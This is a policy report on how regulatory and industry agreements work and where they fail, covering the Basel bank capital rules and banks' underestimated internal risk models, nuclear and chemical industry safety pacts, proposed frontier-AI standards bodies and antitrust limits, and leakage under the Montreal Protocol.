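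Companies have strongly defended their new products. The day after Argentina banned heated tobacco in 2023, Philip Morris's subsidiary said it had suspended a $300 million investment there. At the 2025 Geneva conference, Brazil proposed further measures to prevent nicotine addiction, while Saint Kitts and Nevis proposed a text closer to the industry's position. Sassmannshausen reports that the parties debated for hours without reaching consensus, so they postponed the matter until their 2027 meeting in Armenia.

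A fairer comparison with DuPont would be a cigarette company that supported a binding date for ending cigarette sales. Malaysia came close to testing whether any company would do so with a bill that would have barred anyone born from 2007 onwards from ever buying tobacco. Parliament removed the provision in 2023, and the deputy health minister admitted that the tobacco and vape industry had lobbied successfully against it. New Zealand repealed a similar law before it took effect. RNZ's *'Most deteriorated'* (2025) gives the repeal as one of the main reasons the country fell from second to 53rd place in the interference index.

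## The Basel accords and the banks

A bank can obey an international capital rule without giving up any of its products. The Basel accords set the share of its lending that a bank must fund with shareholders' money instead of deposits and debt. That share depends on how risky the loans are, and since 2007 many of the largest banks have estimated that risk themselves. A bank's estimate that a borrower has a 0.4 per cent chance of defaulting next year is much harder to check than a CFC maker's output.

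### How a capital requirement works

A bank's capital is the money that its shareholders have put in or left in the business. The bank lends this money out along with what it borrows, rather than keeping it in a vault. Losses fall on the shareholders first, so depositors and other creditors lose nothing until the capital is gone. Banks generally prefer to fund themselves with debt, which is cheaper partly because lenders expect governments to rescue large banks. Having little capital lets a bank earn more for its shareholders in good years, but others bear more of the losses when it does badly.

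The first accord, in 1988, called for capital of at least 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets by the end of 1992, according to the Basel Committee. A bank calculates these assets by multiplying each asset by a percentage meant to reflect its risk. In this invented example, with amounts in millions of euros, the bank first uses the 1988 weights and then a lower weight for company loans from its own model.

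| Asset | Amount | 1988 weight | Weighted amount | Weight with own model | Weighted amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 100 | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Home loans | 400 | 50% | 200 | 50% | 200 |
| Company loans | 500 | 100% | 500 | 70% | 350 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **700** | | **550** |
| **Capital required (8%)** | | | **56** | | **44** |

Suppose the bank has 56 million in capital and 944 million in deposits and debt. The new weight lowers its capital requirement by 12 million, although its loans are the same. It can pay the 12 million to shareholders or use it to support about 214 million in new company loans (214 × 70% × 8% ≈ 12). If it does neither, its reported capital ratio still rises from 8 to 10.2 per cent. But if it pays out the 12 million and then loses 50 million on its loans, it becomes insolvent, whereas the original 56 million would have covered the loss.

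### Why countries adopted rules without legal force

The Basel Committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, and its decisions are not law, according to *International organizations* by the Polish financial regulator KNF. Yet virtually every country with active international banks introduced the 1988 accord.

Access to the main financial centres probably best explains how the accord began. After Latin American governments stopped repaying their debts in 1982, the US Congress wanted banks to hold more capital. American banks objected that Japanese competitors, which held less, would take their business. In January 1987 American and British regulators agreed on a common standard and made clear they might apply it to foreign banks too. A large international bank could hardly do without New York and London, so other governments had good reason to negotiate. The committee released its accord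 eighteen months later.

Reputation helped spread the accord beyond the committee's members. Investors and rating agencies compare banks by their Basel ratios, and the International Monetary Fund reviews how well countries supervise their banks. A government that rejected the standard would have had to explain why, and its banks might have paid more to borrow abroad.

Regulators also wanted the accord because each preferred safer banks but worried that stricter rules would put its own banks at a disadvantage. A common minimum made it easier for them to be strict, much as common terms did for the nuclear exporters.

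Adopting a standard on paper is easier than applying it strictly. The 1988 accord left national authorities some discretion over risk weights, and the Basel Committee expected the effect on overall ratios to be negligible. Later evidence is less reassuring. *Supranational Rules, National Discretion*, by Mosk, Ongena and colleagues, examines a 2011 exercise in which European authorities required large banks to raise their capital ratios. Banks reported much more regulatory capital without a matching increase in shareholders' money, mainly by reducing the deductions they made when calculating it. The amounts differed considerably between countries, which suggests that some national authorities were lenient with their own banks.

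### How banks came to measure their own risk

The 1988 accord gave a loan to a sound manufacturer the same risk weight, 100 per cent, as a loan to a failing one. The failing company paid more interest, so a bank could earn more by choosing riskier borrowers without needing more capital. Large banks also learned to sell their safer loans and keep the riskier ones.

In 1993 the committee proposed a standard formula for the risk of losses from trading. Large banks replied that their own models were more accurate, and in 1996 the committee let them use those models. Two industry bodies, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association and the Institute of International Finance, then pressed for greater use of banks' own risk measures for loans. They argued that flat risk weights distorted lending and that a bank knew its borrowers better than any regulator. It also seemed wasteful to measure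 risk once for the bank's managers and again, less accurately, for the supervisor.

The committee accepted much of this in its second accord, Basel II, published in 2004. It kept control of the formula that converts risk into capital but let approved banks supply the inputs. The most important input is the probability that a borrower will default within a year. Banks using the advanced version also estimate how much they would lose after a default.

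The effect of the lobbying is hard to judge, because the industry was right about the faults of the 1988 weights and supervisors wanted to correct them anyway. Regulators also set the formula so that banks using models would need slightly less capital on average, to offset the cost of the new systems. Large banks therefore had a financial reason to adopt the models even if they reported every risk honestly.

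### Different estimates for the same borrower

A company's probability of default does not depend on which bank lends to it, so its banks should arrive at similar estimates. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used this to test how German banks responded to Basel II. Only 45 of the 1,603 banks in their data adopted the new approach, in which a bank's own estimates determined its capital requirements, but those banks made about half of the loans. Supervisors approved the models one group of loans at a time, so for several years a company could have one loan covered by the new approach and another, from a different bank, that was not.

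For the same company in the same year, the estimates that determined capital were 22 to 29 per cent lower than those that did not. They were also lower than the actual default rates. Between 2008 and 2012, banks estimated an average default probability of 1.8 per cent for loans under the new approach, but 2.1 to 3.0 per cent of these loans defaulted each year. For their other loans, the same banks estimated 2.6 per cent, and 1.9 to 2.6 per cent defaulted each year.

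The banks seem to have known that the loans were riskier than they reported. They charged an average of 8.8 per cent interest on loans under the new approach and 7.9 per cent on the others. For the same company, banks with less capital also reported lower default probabilities than banks with more capital did.

Behn and colleagues calculate that banks would have needed another €34.7 billion in capital, or 76 per cent more, for the unsecured part of these loans if the formula had used actual default rates. The data cover a recession, when defaults normally exceed a long-term estimate. But the banks' other loans showed no similar gap between estimated and actual defaults in the same recession, and the gap for these loans lasted until the end of the study period.

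The table shows how the saving arises on an unsecured loan of €10 million. The study's median estimate of the probability of default was 0.38 per cent. If that was 22 per cent too low, the correct figure was about 0.49 per cent. The table applies Basel II's formula to both figures. The formula first calculates what share of borrowers with a given probability of default would default in a year so bad that only one in a thousand is worse.

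| Step | Reported: 0.38% | Corrected: 0.49% |
|---|---|---|
| Defaults in the very bad year | 8.3% | 9.7% |
| Minus defaults expected in an average year | 7.9% | 9.2% |
| Loss if the bank recovers 55% of each loan | 3.6% | 4.1% |
| After the adjustment for a loan of 2.5 years | 4.9% | 5.5% |
| After the committee's general increase of 6% | 5.19% | 5.85% |
| **Capital required** | **€519,000** | **€585,000** |

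The lower estimate saves the bank €66,000 of capital, or €90,000 if the bank's estimate was 29 per cent too low. If shareholders' money costs the bank 8 percentage points a year more than debt, the bank gains only about €5,000 to €7,000 a year on this loan. But across €100 billion of similar loans, the lower estimates would free €660 million to €900 million of capital.

A supervisor would struggle to notice the error. Among 1,000 such borrowers, the bank would predict 3.8 defaults a year, while the correct estimate would be 4.9. Actual defaults vary from year to year by more than this difference through chance alone, so it could take many years of data to prove that the model was wrong.

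Under the formula, underestimating risk also reduces required capital most for the safest borrowers. In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported risk, banks estimated an average default probability of 0.06 per cent, but 0.53 per cent of the loans defaulted. According to Behn and colleagues, an unsecured loan of €10 million in this group required about €190,000 of capital, but would have required €610,000 if the bank had used the actual default rate.

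This does not prove that bankers deliberately falsified their estimates. The estimates did not fall when existing loans moved to the new approach, and the error was larger for loans made after the reform than for those made just before it. One innocent explanation is that a bank wins business from borrowers whose risk its model underestimates, because it offers them the best terms. Behn and colleagues accept that this may have contributed, but they think the higher interest rates suggest that banks had at least some awareness of the risk. Supervisors approved hundreds of models individually and could not see the interest rates on the loans. They may have been overwhelmed, too friendly to the banks, or both.

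American evidence shows a similar pattern. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks’ Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared 15 large banks’ risk estimates for 14,870 loans that several banks had made together. Banks with lower capital ratios tended to report lower default probabilities for the same loans. The difference reached one percentage point, enough to change a typical loan’s risk-weighted amount by 33 per cent. The relationship was strongest for loans to privately held companies, about which outsiders have less information.

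Plosser and Santos found the same relationship when they compared each bank with itself over time, which suggests that it doesn't simply reflect differences in how cautious banks are. They also found that the estimates of banks with little capital explained less of the variation in the interest rates on their loans, as one would expect if these banks left out information they had. Some of the banks were still in a trial period and had not yet begun to use their estimates to set their capital, so their incentive was probably weaker than that of the German banks.

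Differences between banks' risk estimates are not in themselves evidence of manipulation. Firestone and Rezende (2013), in *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?*, also found large differences among nine American banks, but only a few were consistently above or below the others. Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, in *Banking on Disagreement*, link such differences to private information and model choice as well as to incentives. The stronger evidence of manipulation is that banks tend to report less risk when they have more to gain from doing so.

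### Reported trading risk before and during the financial crisis

For trading, a supervisor can compare a bank's estimate with its results much sooner. Banks report a "value at risk", usually the loss they expect to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. A quarter has about 63 trading days, so a bank with an accurate model should exceed that loss about 0.63 times a quarter on average.

*The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) uses 497 quarterly observations from 16 large banks in North America and Europe. The banks averaged 0.54 breaches a quarter between 2002 and 2013, but the average was only 0.09 in the calm years up to 2006 and rose to 1.52 during the financial crisis, from 2007 to 2009.

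Sudden market losses could explain many of those breaches, so Begley and colleagues controlled for each bank's usual number of breaches and for conditions affecting all banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital fell by one standard deviation, it had 1.17 more breaches in the following quarter. Bigger risks alone should not explain this increase, because a bank that took them should also have reported a higher value at risk. The relationship was stronger when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

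Basel rules penalise inaccurate models. A bank with up to four breaches in a year multiplies its value at risk by three to calculate its capital. The multiplier rises from the fifth breach and reaches four at the tenth. A bank that under-reports its risk therefore saves capital immediately and faces a penalty only later, if losses reveal the error. By then it may have recovered or found it easier to raise capital.

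In another test, banks that had just passed the threshold of four breaches had almost five times as many breaches in the next quarter as banks just below it. Begley and colleagues attribute this to incentives, since a bank already under extra scrutiny has less to lose from another breach. The cause could also be that bad models stay bad for a while, although this would not easily explain such a large difference at the threshold. Less money was at stake in trading than in ordinary lending. In 2008 the capital requirement for trading averaged 4.1 per cent of these banks' core capital.

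These studies suggest that a later penalty is a weak deterrent when a firm urgently needs a favourable result. The same problem would affect AI developers' own evaluations if a bad result could delay a release.

### What happened after a poor grade

In 2012 the committee began to assess whether its members' rules matched the agreed text. Experts from other member countries carry out each review and give one of four grades: "compliant", "largely compliant", "materially non-compliant" or "non-compliant". In December 2014 the United States was graded "largely compliant" and the European Union "materially non-compliant".

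The European Union had reduced the capital requirement for loans to small businesses. It had also exempted banks' derivative contracts with many companies from a new charge for the risk that the other party's credit would deteriorate. In the United States, the reviewers were most critical of the rules for securitised loans, partly because Congress had stopped regulators from relying on credit ratings.

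The poor grade had little visible effect on the European Union, which kept the derivatives exemption and in 2019 extended the small-business discount to larger loans. The committee could not fine it, and other countries did not shut out its banks. But several smaller members changed their rules before their reviews were finished. A bad report can presumably do more harm to a small financial centre than to a market too valuable for foreign banks to leave.

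These grades also concern the wording of national rules, so a country could get the best grade while its banks underestimated their risks with properly approved models. The committee studied that problem separately in 2013 by asking 32 banks to assess the same borrowers. It found that differences in their estimates could move some banks' capital ratios by as much as two percentage points from a benchmark of 10 per cent.

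In 2017 the committee responded with a floor. A bank that uses its own models must now count its risk-weighted assets as at least 72.5 per cent of the figure given by the standard weights. The bank in the first example has standard risk-weighted assets of €700 million, so its floor is €507.5 million. It could still use its model's figure of €550 million, but if a more optimistic model produced €400 million, it would have to use €507.5 million. The floor limits what a bank can gain from a low estimate, though it does not make the estimates accurate.

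### The dispute over the "Basel III endgame"

American bankers call the 2017 reforms the "Basel III endgame" because the reforms complete the third accord, which followed the financial crisis. In July 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other US agencies proposed rules to carry out the reforms. The rules would have applied to every bank with at least $100 billion in assets. Three banks of that size had failed earlier that year, which strengthened the case for including banks that large. The agencies estimated that the affected banks would need 16 per cent more core capital.

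The industry's campaign was unusually public for such a technical subject. Trade associations bought television advertisements warning that loans would become more expensive, and bank executives repeated the warning to a Senate committee in December 2023. The associations also prepared to challenge the rules in court. Housing organisations, farmers and investors in renewable energy raised their own objections.

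In March 2024 Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, told Congress that he expected "broad and material changes". That September Michael Barr, then responsible for supervision at the Fed, outlined a version that would raise the largest banks' requirements by 9 per cent. The agencies never formally issued it because they could not agree. After the change of president, Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal, took over Barr's responsibilities.

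On 19 March 2026 the agencies started again with three linked proposals. Mondaq's *Agencies' Capital Proposals Seek To Reduce Regulatory Burden And Extend Capital Relief* describes them. One covers the largest international banks, another revises the standard weights for other banks, and the third, from the Federal Reserve alone, changes the capital surcharge for the most important global banks. The proposals would set capital requirements below their existing level.

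| Version | Estimated change in required core capital | Banks in the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | +16% | Affected bank holding companies |
| September 2024 outline | +9% | The most important global banks |
| March 2026 proposals | −2.4% or −4.8% | The largest banks |

The two figures for 2026 come from law firms. Holland & Knight's *U.S. Banking Agencies Propose New Rules To Reduce Regulatory Capital Requirements For Banks* gives a reduction of up to 4.8 per cent if all the proposals pass, while Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* gives 2.4 per cent. The figures may cover different parts of the package. Both articles give a reduction of nearly 8 per cent for the smallest group of banks.

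The rules were still not final on 1 December 2026. In testimony that day, Bowman said the Federal Reserve expected to finish them shortly but gave no date, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

### Miscalibrated or diluted?

The banks had serious arguments against the 2023 version. The Federal Reserve already tests whether large banks could survive severe trading losses and sets extra capital accordingly, so a new capital requirement for trading would have partly counted the same risk twice. Another requirement, for losses from events such as fraud and failed systems, would have increased with a bank's fee income even if the business earning the fees was fairly safe. The agencies had also chosen higher risk weights for some home loans than the international standard required.

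Banks also warned that higher requirements would push lending to companies that are not regulated as banks. The agencies accepted this argument in 2026, saying they wanted to reduce the incentive for lending to "migrate outside of the regulated banking sector" (quoted in Mondaq). But their change of view is weak evidence that the banks were right, because the agencies had new leaders, including an opponent of the original proposal.

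Correcting those faults could justify a smaller increase, but it does not by itself justify a reduction. Supporters of the 2023 proposal can point out that several large banks had just failed and that the committee designed the 2017 reforms to make banks' ratios more reliable. Olson's argument about lobbying also applies, since a few dozen banks bear the costs of extra capital while everyone who would suffer in a banking crisis benefits from it. Holland & Knight lists share buybacks and acquisitions, as well as new lending, among the possible uses of the capital banks no longer need.

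The evidence supports part of each case. The industry identified real flaws, and its campaign probably helped to stop the increase, but the final turn towards lower requirements also depended on an election. The banks did not win on every point. Although the agencies gave up the increase in capital, the 2026 proposals would still address self-measurement by requiring large American banks to use standard weights instead of their own credit models. This change affects American banks less than it would have affected German banks, because American banks already have to meet the stricter of two requirements, one from their models and one from the standard weights.

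### How the American delay spread

British regulators had planned to apply the reforms from January 2025. After two shorter postponements, they announced in January 2025 that they would wait until January 2027, and gave uncertainty about the American rules as the main reason. A London trading business that had to hold more capital than its New York competitors would have had to charge more or earn less.

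The European Union introduced most of the reforms in January 2025 but postponed the new trading rules by a year, and later by another. This selective delay is consistent with concern about American competition, because European banks compete directly with American ones in trading, whereas a German savings bank that lends to a local builder seldom has an American rival. The common minimum had spread because the United States and Britain threatened to apply it to foreign banks. When the United States did not apply the new version, other governments no longer faced that pressure, and they lost the assurance that competitors would face the same costs.

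## Safety pacts among firms: reactor operators and chemical plants

Reactor operators and chemical makers each wrote safety rules for themselves after a disaster. The reactor pact probably made American nuclear plants safer, while the chemical pact seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution. The White House Accord also relies on companies' own commitments, so knowing how the two pacts differed is useful.

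### Reactor operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania after a valve stuck open and the operators misread what was happening. Nearly the same fault had occurred at an Ohio plant eighteen months earlier, but nobody had made sure that other operators learned from it. Later in 1979, the industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American company that runs a reactor belongs to it.

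The standard account of the reactor operators' safety pact is Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power for all of them. If fifty operators had equally risky plants, each would face 98 per cent of that danger from plants it did not control, so it would have good reason to pay for inspections of the other operators' plants.

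About every two years, INPO sends a team that includes engineers from other companies to watch crews at work in each plant. The institute then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5. Rees describes an annual meeting at which the head of INPO showed the chief executives one another's grades, by company name. Besides embarrassment, operators face financial pressure, because their mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums.

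Peer pressure did not always work. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, changed little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO depends on the NRC, and this case supports him, because INPO's criticism dislodged the executives only after the NRC had closed the plant.

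Nuclear operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster. It organises peer reviews, but it has to work with national regulators of very different strength. Tokyo Electric Power was a member when a tsunami wrecked its Fukushima plant in 2011. WANO's reviews had concentrated on daily operation. It added preparation for severe accidents and made its reviews more frequent only after the accident.

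### How much credit does INPO deserve?

American reactors improved a great deal after 1979. They produced 56 per cent of their potential output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000, according to the US Energy Information Administration. A plant that seldom breaks down also triggers its safety systems less often, although output is not itself a measure of safety. The serious incidents that the NRC counted also became much rarer.

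Several other things could explain this. The NRC ordered extensive changes to equipment and training after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience with plants that had been new in the 1970s. In the 1990s many states opened their electricity markets to competition, and specialised companies bought reactors from local utilities. Davis and Wolfram, in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), link these changes to a 10 per cent rise in operating performance.

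Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Rees relies on interviews and documents, which are good evidence that executives took the grades seriously but cannot show how many accidents INPO prevented. Both INPO and the NRC overlooked corrosion at Davis-Besse, the Ohio plant with the earlier valve fault. In 2002 workers there found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor lid down to a thin inner lining.

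### Responsible Care

A gas leak from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in December 1984. Chemical companies feared much stricter laws, and in 1988 their American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to accept codes on pollution, accidents, transport and dealings with neighbours. They graded their own progress and reported it to the association.

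Chemical companies could stay out of the association, so researchers had the comparison group that INPO lacks. They also had data from outside the programme, because a federal law passed after Bhopal requires plants to report their toxic emissions publicly. The plants estimate the emissions themselves, so a member that reported more honestly would look dirtier than it was.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation without Sanctions*, used these reports for about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and type of business. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and may have improved more slowly. King and Lenox attribute this to the lack of penalties, as the association had not expelled any member for ignoring the codes.

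Comparing members with non-members can mislead if companies join because they have a pollution problem. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, corrected for this selection using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They estimate that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with statistically equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the difference amounts to three to four years of ordinary progress. Members may have relied on the programme's reputation instead of reducing pollution, but the study does not establish a motive.

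The same two researchers found a very different result for accidents in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), which estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, or 69.3 per cent. This implies a fall from about 4.3 to 1.3. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment and appears in the news, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on other people. A pact with weak penalties may therefore still help companies do what is already in their interest.

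From around 2005, the association required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. The auditors visit headquarters and a sample of plants, but they check whether a company has sound procedures and follows them, not whether it pollutes less. Both pollution studies end too early to test the requirement's effect. Evidence from another programme is encouraging. Potoski and Prakash (2005), in *Covenants with Weak Swords*, found that American plants certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard with outside audits, reduced their emissions faster than other plants.

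### What separated the two pacts

| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges a member | Visitors, including engineers from other companies | The member itself |
| Penalty for doing badly | Embarrassment before peers, dearer insurance | Expulsion, which the association did not use |
| Regulator | The NRC can close the plant | Government enforces pollution law, but not the codes |
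| Who sees the results | Other operators, the insurer and the NRC | Mainly the association |

Both industries had a shared reputation to protect. Barnett and King (2008) found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, but less so after Responsible Care began. Investors apparently gave the industry credit for a programme that had not reduced its pollution. A shared reputation can thus motivate companies to create a pact without making them carry it out.

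Confidentiality is harder to judge. INPO keeps its reports from the public so that plant staff will speak openly, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold reports that INPO had given it voluntarily. The secrecy does limited damage because the people who receive the reports can punish a bad plant. It would do much more harm in a pact where nobody who saw the results could punish a firm.

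Operators could also be frank with one another at little risk to their business, because most of them were local monopolies in the 1980s. A utility in Georgia could not take customers from one in Illinois. AI developers, however, sell to the same customers. An accident at one developer might bring strict rules for all of them, but it might also send that developer's customers to a competitor.

### A standards body for AI

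In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed an American standards body in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. Developers would pay most of its costs, and independent experts would sit on its board. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their most capable models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if necessary. Hassabis wanted it running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

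His model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokers. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) describes it as a private non-profit, funded by its members' fees, that writes and enforces rules and licenses individual brokers. Its power comes from federal law, which requires firms that deal in securities with the public to join, so a firm that FINRA expels loses that business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can punish FINRA itself.

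The SEC had to use that last power in 1996, when it censured FINRA's predecessor for failing to police Nasdaq dealers, who were among its own members, and made it spend $100 million on better supervision. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz had noticed that the dealers almost never quoted many leading shares in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide.

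Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had begun to discuss such a body by September. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was reportedly considering a version that would report to the SEC, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the idea, according to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*. An executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. By late September the three companies planned to go ahead without government oversight, as Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, citing The Information. Their Standards Authority for Frontier AI would set rules for testing models and reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors, but nobody had explained how it would enforce the rules.

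The companies hoped to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article from 2 December, reports that there were no new laws and "no real enforcement", and does not mention the authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay published two days earlier that only a legal mandate could ensure that every company complied.

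Without the SEC's part, this plan resembles early Responsible Care more than FINRA, although outside auditors would be an important improvement. A developer that failed a test could presumably release its model anyway or leave the plan. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers alone cannot change companies' behaviour, and that companies must also be obliged to fix the problems testers find.

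INPO's method would also be difficult to copy, because the engineers best able to judge an AI developer work for its competitors. Amodei has instead proposed placing independent evaluators inside companies, which would keep the right to redact proprietary information. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the law professor Lilian Edwards calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". INPO's visitors are less exposed to this risk because they return to other companies afterward.

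### Why competition law limits such pacts

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals outright, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the harms and benefits of others. They would probably apply the second, more lenient approach to a shared safety test. An agreement to develop AI more slowly is riskier because a court could see it as a limit on output or innovation, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

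A safety rationale may not protect an agreement from antitrust law. American engineers once banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low prices would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Supreme Court rejected that defence in 1978. In 1969 the Justice Department also accused American carmakers of using their joint research on exhaust pollution to delay the equipment that would reduce it. The carmakers settled without a trial.

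Amodei acknowledged the problem when he called for a coordinated slowdown on 12 September and asked the government for a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman said companies need not wait for an exemption. Six days after Amodei's call, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that their leaders' public statements amounted to an illegal agreement (Los Angeles Times, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Public agreement with an essay seems weak evidence of a binding pact, but defending such a suit is expensive even for a company that wins.

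*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, had already said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an exemption, according to *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026). The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division was more welcoming and offered to meet any developer with a specific concern.

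Jonathan Kanter, who previously ran that division, argues that genuine safety work needs no exemption because the law does not prohibit it. His argument is persuasive for sharing threat information, which the two agencies declared generally acceptable for cybersecurity in 2014. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. A Senate bill from July 2026, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, contains an exemption, but its definitions suggest it is mainly about protecting models from theft and sabotage.

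Uncertainty about competition law may already discourage modest cooperation. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models already on sale. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that competition law may have kept them from including unreleased models. The companies' wish to protect trade secrets could explain the omission equally well.

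The history of stock exchanges suggests a way to make such a pact lawful and enforceable. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the New York Stock Exchange for cutting off two outside dealers' telephone connections without a hearing, at a time when the SEC could not review such decisions. In 1975 the Court let the exchange's fixed commissions stand because Congress had given the SEC power over them. A law that put an AI standards body under a government agency could protect the body's members from similar suits, and would give smaller companies a way to appeal its decisions. The Canadian developer Cohere has reason to want such appeals, since its chief executive accuses the large American developers of forming a "cartel", CNA reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*.

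## Producers outside the agreement and illegal producers inside it

When the members of an agreement cut production, everyone else gets a chance to sell more. Economists call this leakage:

leakage = rise in output among producers the rule does not bind ÷ cut in output among producers it binds

Suppose a treaty's members cut their output of a harmful chemical from 100 tonnes to 40, and non-members were making 20 tonnes at the start.

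| Non-members' new output | Leakage | Change in world output |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tonnes | 0% | −60 tonnes |
| 35 tonnes | 15 ÷ 60 = 25% | −45 tonnes |
| 80 tonnes | 60 ÷ 60 = 100% | None |
| 95 tonnes | 75 ÷ 60 = 125% | +15 tonnes |

If non-members replace all the production that members cut (100 per cent leakage), the agreement has no benefit, because production has only moved. If non-members do more harm per tonne, less leakage cancels the benefit. For example, if they do 1.5 times as much harm per tonne, the benefit is gone once leakage reaches 67 per cent (1 ÷ 1.5).

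Non-members' increase and members' cut should both be measured against what each group would have produced without the agreement. If non-members' output rose from 20 to 35 tonnes but would have reached 30 anyway, only 5 of the 15 additional tonnes are leakage, or 8 per cent of the cut.

Production can escape an agreement in three ways. Non-members can expand, firms under the rule can move the activity to a form or place that the rule does not cover, and producers in member states can break the law. Illegal production makes the real cut smaller than the reported one, though it is not strictly leakage because the rule binds those producers. If members report a cut of 60 tonnes but secretly produce 10, the real cut is 50. If non-members then add 15 tonnes, they offset 30 per cent of the real cut, compared with 25 per cent of the reported one.

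### Closing the market to non-members

The Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined. UNEP's *Article 4* required each party to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Later bans covered products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. Parties also had to stop subsidising exports of equipment that would help a non-party make the chemicals. A country that joined the treaty but rejected a later amendment counted as a non-party for the substances in that amendment, so it could not accept only the easy duties and keep trading freely in the substances it had refused to control.

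The 1987 version, also published by UNEP, was weaker because it prohibited only developing-country members from exporting to non-parties. Industrial countries could continue exporting to them, but from 1993 such exports would have counted against their own consumption limits.

Products made with CFCs but not containing them were harder to control. A customs officer can find the refrigerant in an air conditioner but cannot tell whether a factory cleaned a circuit board with CFC-113. The treaty required the parties to study a ban on such products, and in 1993 they decided a ban was not feasible.

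Despite the bans, a non-party could go on trading if the parties found that it kept to the limits and reported its data. A UNEP list of decisions shows that they applied this exception to Colombia, which had not yet joined. A government could thus avoid the ban by changing its conduct, even before it formally joined.

The economist Scott Barrett argues in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the bans changed the choice facing a hesitant government. Without them, a country did best by staying out and enjoying an ozone layer that others paid to protect. The bans made staying out more expensive as more countries joined. Suppose, for illustration, that staying out saves a country $30 million a year in conversion costs but loses it $1 million in trade for every per cent of the world market inside the treaty. The country gains by joining only once members make up more than 30 per cent of the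 market. The treaty started well above such a threshold, because it could not take effect until countries with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it. Members also had good reason to enforce the bans, since blocking imports from outsiders protected their own producers.

This argument is hard to test because nearly every country joined and members seldom had to use the bans. Bertelsen (2024), in *Lessons for Climate Action*, credits limits on market access for the growth from 46 early members to universal ratification in 2009. But he heads an organisation that wants similar trade measures for carbon. The Multilateral Fund fits the timing about as well, since China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after industrial countries had agreed to pay for the conversion.

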